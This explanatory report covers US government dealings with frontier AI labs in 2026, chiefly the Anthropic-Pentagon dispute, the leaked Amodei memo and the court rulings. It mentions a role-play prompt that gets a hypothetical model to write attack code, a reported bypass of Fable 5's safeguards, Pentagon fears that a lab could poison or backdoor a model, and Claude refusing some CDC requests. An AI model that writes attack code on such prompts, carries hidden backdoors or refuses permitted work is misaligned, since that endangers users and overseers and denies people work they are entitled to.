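# The US government and frontier AI labs in 2026: leaks, safety disclosures and trust

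## How did Washington and the AI labs deal with each other before 2026?

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (whose AI division is Google DeepMind) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Since 2023, federal officials have wanted to know what these models can do before the public gets them, largely because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as readily as defenders. Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI safety law, as Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* noted in July 2026, so officials have relied on promises, executive orders and powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

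In 2026 this arrangement came under heavy strain. President Donald Trump's administration shut Anthropic out of federal work and then used export law to force two of its models offline, while asking the same companies to submit new models for testing voluntarily. Leaked documents, private warnings and companies' accounts of their own failures played a part throughout. Whether these disclosures increased or reduced trust between the two sides depends partly on their relationship beforehand.

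### The parties

The federal government has no single AI regulator. In January 2025 the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave responsibility for AI policy to the president's science adviser, his national security adviser and a "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto". David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the special advisor in 2025. By June 2026 he had moved to a looser advisory role, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an account in Fortune. Herrera and Nolan describe the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as leading the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at breaking into software. The Treasury took the lead largely because cyberattacks using such a model could threaten the financial system.

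The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, includes both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). CAISI, part of the government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Axios put its operating budget at $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has assigned it. BIS runs export controls, the rules that require a government licence before certain goods or technology go to a foreign country or person. The scientists who ask a lab for early access therefore work in the same department as the officials who can restrict its product. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists BIS among the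 offices CAISI will regularly collaborate with.

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is mainly a customer of the AI labs. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and works on cyber defence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that an executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury joint duties to detect software vulnerabilities.

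Roles also overlap within the industry. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and that Amazon researchers test Anthropic's models for weaknesses.

### Promises, then a duty, then promises again

Formal cooperation began on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they pledged to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information with governments and one another on managing risks.

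The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments and is worded more loosely than the announcement suggests. It is fairly specific about testing, where companies would "red-team" major new models, meaning attack them deliberately to find flaws, and would look at biological, chemical and cyber risks as well as a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing what they learned about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised to publish reports on each significant new model, but could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. Where the text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than anything on the market in mid-2023, and it sets no penalty for breaking any of the eight commitments.

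Three months later Biden turned part of this into a legal duty. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed Commerce to require reports, "on an ongoing basis", from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Companies had to report on:

- their training of such models, under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
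- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether the model lowered the barrier to biological weapons or could find and exploit software flaws.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. The duty was only to report, and section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to hold up a release.

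The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from July 2024, traces the duty to section 705 of the act, which lets the president collect information from companies. Commerce had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of particular industries, so a standing duty to report was unusual. A White House fact sheet of 29 January 2024 announced that agencies had used the act to compel reports of safety test results. According to the memorandum, Commerce had published no details of what it required as of July 2024. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes a mandatory survey that BIS had sent to companies it had identified as developers. In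 September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports (summarised in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*).

Alongside the reporting duty, the government arranged to test models itself. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. With this access, government scientists could look for problems that the companies had missed in the tests they reported. But the agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic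 Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it as item (ggg). Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, refers to Biden's order as already "revoked", although some accounts, including Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, credit the later order with the revocation. Executive Order 14179 told agencies to identify what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "AI dominance". The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, justified the revocation by saying that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

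In June 2025 Lutnick kept the government's testing body but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI. In a statement, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The body's assignment changed less than the rhetoric. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and coordinate with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), a legal analysis in Lawfare, reports that by May 2026 the leading labs were giving CAISI their models for testing, though they had no duty to do so.

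### What officials could still compel

Revoking the order ended the instruction to Commerce but did not change the Defense Production Act. Lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. The Institute for Law & AI considered the public arguments against Biden's use of it weak, but granted that an open-ended peacetime duty raised real worries about executive overreach. Ball and Frazier are more doubtful. They read the part of the act that contains section 705 as a collection of administrative provisions, useful for finding weak points in supply chains, and conclude that none of the act's powers neatly covers forcing a lab to hand over a model.

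The two analyses are partly about different things. Biden had demanded test results, while Ball and Frazier were assessing a plan, discussed in spring 2026, for the government to have the model itself before release. A president who wanted to restore the demand for test results could probably have issued a new order and had some hope of defending it in court, but nobody had found a clear power to make a lab submit a model and wait for approval. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a dispute over military use of Claude set off a new debate about emergency powers over AI companies. As of July 2026 Trump had not invoked the act against a lab, according to Axios. His June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, in a passage that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has quoted against him.

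Officials had other means of pressure. Agencies could refuse a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce consumer protection law. BIS could send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular export now requires a licence, although before 2026 its AI controls had applied mainly to chips. These tools were better suited to restricting a model than to learning about it. With section 705 unused, officials depended on what people chose to tell them about a new model's capabilities.

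### How safety information reaches officials

Suppose a fictional lab called Halden finds that its unreleased model will write working attack code if the user first asks it to play a security teacher.

A Halden engineer who thinks managers are hiding the result sends the internal test report to a newspaper. This is a leak, meaning that internal information becomes public without the permission of the organisation it came from. Leaks can also be accidental, as when someone leaves a draft on an unprotected web page. Officials learn of the problem at the same time as everyone else, often from only part of the information.

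Halden's head of safety could instead call CAISI, describe the flaw and ask its testers to check it before launch. This is a private safety disclosure, a warning given to officials or the developer but not to the public. A customer or rival that discovers the flaw could make the same call, and Halden might not know what the caller said. Private disclosure gives officials time to act, but outsiders cannot judge whether they acted sensibly.

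Halden could instead describe the flaw in the safety report it publishes with the model. This is a public disclosure, a developer's own account of a risk, failure or incident. Anyone can check it or hold it against the company, and attackers can read it too.

Under Biden, AI labs privately disclosed information to the government both because a reporting duty required it and because they had agreed to in 2024. Once the duty was gone, disclosure depended on consent, and so on what can be called regulatory trust between the two sides. Officials need to believe that a company is telling them what matters and will act on it. The company needs to believe that officials will use the information fairly, and that a candid report will not end up in the press or lead to a penalty that a less candid rival escapes. Ball and Frazier raised the company's concern when they urged CISA to guard shared model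 information carefully, "lest labs conclude that cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership."

An official can trust a company in this sense without liking it or agreeing with it politically. The official may find the company's lobbying insufferable and still believe its test results. That trust weakens when the official starts to see the test results as part of the lobbying.

### Anthropic and the administration at the end of 2025

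In October 2025, Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives but did not dispute its test results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks was in effect accusing a rich lab of frightening legislators into passing rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

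Clark called the attack "perplexing" and described Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Later that month, chief executive Dario Amodei gave a longer answer in a statement that Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents as a response to Sacks's post. Amodei said that SB 53, the California bill Anthropic had backed, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He acknowledged opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had voted down 99 to 1, and repeated that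 he would prefer one federal standard.

The exemption is a good answer on SB 53, because it is hard to see how a law could be meant to crush small companies when it exempts them. It is weaker evidence about the other state bills Sacks may have had in mind, and nothing can settle a dispute about motive. Neither man spelled out that the charge, if believed, gives officials reason to discount the next warning about AI as commercial strategy, even one made privately and in good faith.

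There were also ordinary policy differences. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic had praised much of the July plan but asked for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers. In his October statement, Amodei argued that selling American chips to China was a bigger danger to the country's lead than any one state law. Herrera and Nolan report that Sacks had earlier called the company "woke".

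Despite this, the government was still buying from Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Anthropic was also offering Claude to federal agencies for $1, and Claude was running on classified networks through partners such as the software company Palantir. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Claude as "extensively deployed" for work such as intelligence analysis. At the start of 2026, national security agencies relied on Anthropic as a supplier, even though one of the president's main AI advisers had publicly dismissed its warnings as salesmanship.

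### Dates in 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publishes a statement on Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon | Amodei |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools | Business Today |
| April | Anthropic releases Mythos to a small group of selected organisations | Herrera and Nolan |
| 2 June | Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security comes out | Just Security |
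| 5 June | The administration releases a national security memorandum on AI | Just Security |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Bessent of a way past those safeguards | Herrera and Nolan |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic takes both offline | Herrera and Nolan |
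| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Center for American Progress |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework that the June order requires | Axios |

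## Did a leaked memo cost Anthropic its Pentagon business?

On 4 March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an angry memo that Dario Amodei had written to Anthropic's staff. The same day, Anthropic received a letter from the Pentagon designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Officials had announced that decision on 27 February and signed it on 3 March, so the leak could not have caused it, although some reporters treated the memo as a cause. The memo probably damaged some private talks that were still going on, but it is harder to establish how badly.

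Much of the chronology comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The dates do not depend on her conclusions about motive, which remain contested because an appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's parallel challenge a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

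### The two exceptions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than a commercial customer's, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets with no human involved. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them because, after delivering the model, it could not see what military users typed into it. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

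In autumn 2025 Anthropic and defence officials discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put such a clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

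The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Amodei replied that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried him most. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to do joint research on the problem, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

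Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. In emails that became public in mid-2026, he called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and wrote that the department drew no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Having to work out in the middle of an operation whether a supplier's exception applies is a real problem for a commander and a good reason to choose another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover if the Pentagon wanted one.

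### Reports from unnamed sources

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March, and Lin describes the private negotiations as consistently respectful. The dispute was much rougher in public. In mid-February, a senior administration official said the Pentagon was considering cutting Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

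In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, published by the news outlet Semafor on 24 February, Albergotti (2026) described a quarrel from early December. Michael had asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft contract had allowed missile defence. Albergotti also returned to an earlier story that an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that a Palantir executive had taken the question for disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

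The Pentagon's formal case included similar allegations. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and had questioned a permitted military use of Claude. He later said the first allegation referred to a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call in real time for an exception. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the sanctions, that he had no objection to the operation in question.

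Each side resented the other's publicity. Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about "noise", and Amodei objected to public statements by "senior administration officials". In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of using good-faith talks for its own public relations. Anthropic had argued its case publicly, through a long essay Amodei published in January on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons and an interview he gave to the *New York Times* on 12 February. But officials were also briefing reporters. It is not known whether their superiors had approved the briefings, so some of the resulting reports may not have been leaks in the strict sense.

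Lin noted that nobody in the record had questioned Anthropic's trustworthiness or raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing suggests that publicity may have contributed to the outcome, although by February the two sides were also running out of concessions to make.

### The deadline and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude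 without restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On X, Michael called him a "liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026).

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and called the decision "final". In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it had not yet heard directly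 from the Pentagon or the White House about the negotiations.

Much of the damage to Anthropic's government business followed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that Friday, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced it was suspending Anthropic's models. On Monday 2 March, the Treasury announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The Information had not yet published the memo, so none of these agencies could have been reacting to it.

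### OpenAI's deal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff in a memo that he would hold the same lines as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). On the evening of the ban on Anthropic, he announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on classified systems.

The Pentagon had its own reasons to want a second supplier. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access.

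OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the contract's protections. The models run only in the cloud, which OpenAI argues rules out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. OpenAI also runs its own classifiers to check for forbidden uses, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government.

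The contract's limits on weapons and surveillance depend heavily on existing rules. Under the wording OpenAI published, its model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon rules require human control. If Hegseth relaxed the policy, the limit might shrink too. OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes the standards as of signing. The published text partly supports that reading, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the clause on human control refers to department policy in general.

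OpenAI's employees were among the critics. On 2 March the company announced extra language forbidding deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The Pentagon had therefore accepted OpenAI's written limit on the use of purchased data three days after banning Anthropic. Lawyers warned, however, that words such as "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that the government described as incidental. OpenAI also told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked them to offer every lab the same terms.

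### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei wrote his memo within a few hours of the two announcements and the OpenAI deal. The 1,600-word memo went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

Amodei told them that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. He added that it had not offered "dictator-style praise" either, as he said Altman had. Semafor later summarised this as Amodei calling Trump a petty dictator. In the published passages he was mocking Altman's flattery, though that distinction probably mattered little to the White House.

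He criticised OpenAI just as harshly. He wrote that safeguards like those in its contract were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", because a model cannot detect whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing belong to Americans, and a user can lie to it. He accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic and so making it easier for the administration to punish the company, and described OpenAI's employees as "sort of a gullible bunch".

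Amodei also wrote in the memo that, near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company removed a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase covered the surveillance he feared most, and he found the request "very suspicious".

Amodei had little reason to expect people outside Anthropic to read the memo. Heath (2026) could find only one earlier leak of his messages to staff, according to *Dario's big leak*. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was by then an "out-of-date assessment". He also said Anthropic had not leaked it or asked anyone else to, because escalation was not in the company's interest.

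### Did the leak cause the sanction?

In *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, published in Semafor on 6 March, Albergotti (2026) reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute so that the military could keep Claude and Anthropic could keep growing. People familiar with the matter told him that the administration was furious after the leak, and that the memo "egged them on" to carry out the threat of designation.

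But by then officials had carried out most of Hegseth's threat. He made it on 24 February, announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, a day after Michael completed his supporting memorandum. The government's index dates The Information's article to 4 March. The determination does not mention Amodei's memo, and Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed. The memo had more than 2,000 recipients, so someone could have tipped off officials earlier, but no evidence of this has emerged.

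Albergotti's sources may still have been right about the White House. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* reported that days had passed after the deadline without the Pentagon sending a formal designation, and Michael was still trading drafts with Amodei. Some officials could well have been seeking a settlement while others finished the paperwork. Hegseth may also have had a signed letter in hand and sent it because of the leak. The letter was dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on the 4th, but nobody can say whether the article came first without knowing what time the letter was sent. At most, the leak would have led Hegseth to deliver sooner a decision he had already made.

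Anthropic's deliberate public statements are a much more likely cause than the leaked memo. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the sanctions. The government responded that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly.

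### Did it make the sanction harsher?

The Pentagon's one visible step immediately after the leak came on 5 March, when its chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to defence contracts. But the 180 days almost exactly matched the six months Trump had set on 27 February.

The ban's legal scope had narrowed in the meantime. Hegseth's post had forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The letter that arrived on 4 March relied on a statute covering sensitive national security systems, and Amodei read it as applying only to Claude's use in Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar view, and the company kept Claude available to its other customers. The published documents do not show that anger over the memo changed the terms of the ban.

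The government did later use the leak in court. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael cited The Information's article to defend a designation that Hegseth had signed before the article appeared. The leak presumably also made it harder for any official to push for a compromise, since that would now mean defending a company whose chief executive had accused the administration of rewarding donors and flatterers. On a podcast on 6 March, Michael said he did not want defence companies designing weapons with Claude because he could not trust its outputs, given how "wedded" Anthropic was to its own policy preferences. But he had made much the same argument about hidden biases on 2 March, before the leak, so the leak cannot have been its source.

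### Did it spoil the talks?

The evidence that the leak did harm is stronger here. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Michael had largely restored Anthropic's wording on bulk data collection, the subject that had made Amodei suspicious a week earlier. He asked for one further change, replacing "only as permitted under" the law with "in accordance with" it.

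Even that change mattered, because the first phrase arguably allows anything the law does not forbid, while the second requires the law to permit it. Amodei worried mainly about surveillance that the law had failed to forbid. We don't know whether he would have given way. Michael also wrote that he was "running out of time", so he was under pressure before the leak could have changed anything.

The Information published the memo that day, apparently shortly after Michael's email. On 5 March Amodei was still describing "productive conversations", and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that negotiations had resumed. Michael then posted on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. Axios wrote that the memo had put the talks in jeopardy. The Information, assessing the effect of its own story, wrote that the memo had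 "derailed" them.

Timing alone cannot show that the memo ended the talks. In the same two days, Anthropic also received the designation and said it would challenge it in court, and either could have ended them. Michael's public posts are also weak evidence of what he was doing in private, since he had called Amodei a liar the week before and kept negotiating. According to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal. They were urging both sides to try again, which gave them a reason to understate the remaining disagreement.

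Anthropic filed its lawsuit on 9 March, so the suit cannot explain Michael's post on 5 March, but it may help explain why the two sides did not quickly resume talks. Most likely, the leak hurt a negotiation that the designation had already put in serious danger. Anthropic was soon back in contact with the administration. On 17 April Amodei was due at the White House to meet Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026) called the meeting a breakthrough and linked it to the administration's recognition of what Mythos could do.

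## Can the government penalise a company because it does not trust it?

By the end of September 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a security risk. There were two cases because Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin held on 27 August that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that officials' loss of trust in an outspoken supplier does not make that supplier a saboteur. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its systems, mainly because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

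### The two laws

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in its defence legislation for 2011. An analysis in Lawfare traces it to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or commanding troops. The danger Congress described was that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or subvert it in some other way. The secretary must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered.

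The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Hegseth used the part at 41 U.S.C. § 4713. It defines supply chain risk to include the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whereas the older law requires an adversary. An agency normally has to warn the supplier and hear its response before excluding it, but can act first if the matter is urgent.

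Under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days after the notice to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear the challenge, as Lawfare explained when Anthropic filed. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in an ordinary trial court, along with President Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's order to military contractors. Anthropic filed both the petition and the lawsuit on 9 March.

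| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

### Opposite results in the spring

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a measure while a case continues. She called the government's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. Her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, gave examples of how far the sanctions reached beyond military systems. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's order would have disqualified a defence contractor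 for using Claude to power a customer service chatbot.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The administration complied with it, removing the label so that government employees and contractors could keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. They had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful. The law firm Jones Walker notes that they called the questions "novel and difficult" and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, which turned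 out to matter a great deal in both courts.

### What was left of the Pentagon's case

Emil Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March contained the Pentagon's entire analysis of the risk. He claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might "drift", growing worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also claimed that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

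Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that a Claude model does not change once it is running on a military system, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account. Lin could therefore treat it as undisputed, though that is weaker than confirmation by an independent inspection.

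The government's position shifted. In his 17 March declaration, Michael still considered it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of updates. By summer the government was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that it feared Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

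It is reasonable to worry about hidden flaws in any AI lab's future models, since testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin concluded in her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on.

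The government gave several reasons for losing trust in Anthropic. The company had insisted on its usage limits and questioned a military operation. In 2025 Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, though Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also relied heavily on the company's public conduct. He objected that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and wrote that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had helped turn a manageable business negotiation into an unacceptable threat.

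A customer can reasonably dislike all of this and go elsewhere, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it wanted. She objected to using distrust as grounds for a formal finding of danger, with penalties that reached companies and agencies outside the military. She found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere with an operation or planned to, and said it would be surprising for a company to negotiate cordially for months before committing sabotage.

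### Retaliation for speech

To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still have won by proving it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that the case concerned a contract negotiation and involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that the limits on military AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in contract negotiations. As evidence of the government's motive, she cited Michael's complaints about the press and Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". She saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before the paperwork existed,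 except to make a public example of the company.

She also used one of the government's own arguments against it. If the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, signing the contract would not have removed that danger, so the refusal to sign could not explain the sanctions. The government might reply that a signature would have restored its confidence. But it is unclear how a contract term could restore confidence in what a company will secretly do, and officials had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while its restrictions were in force.

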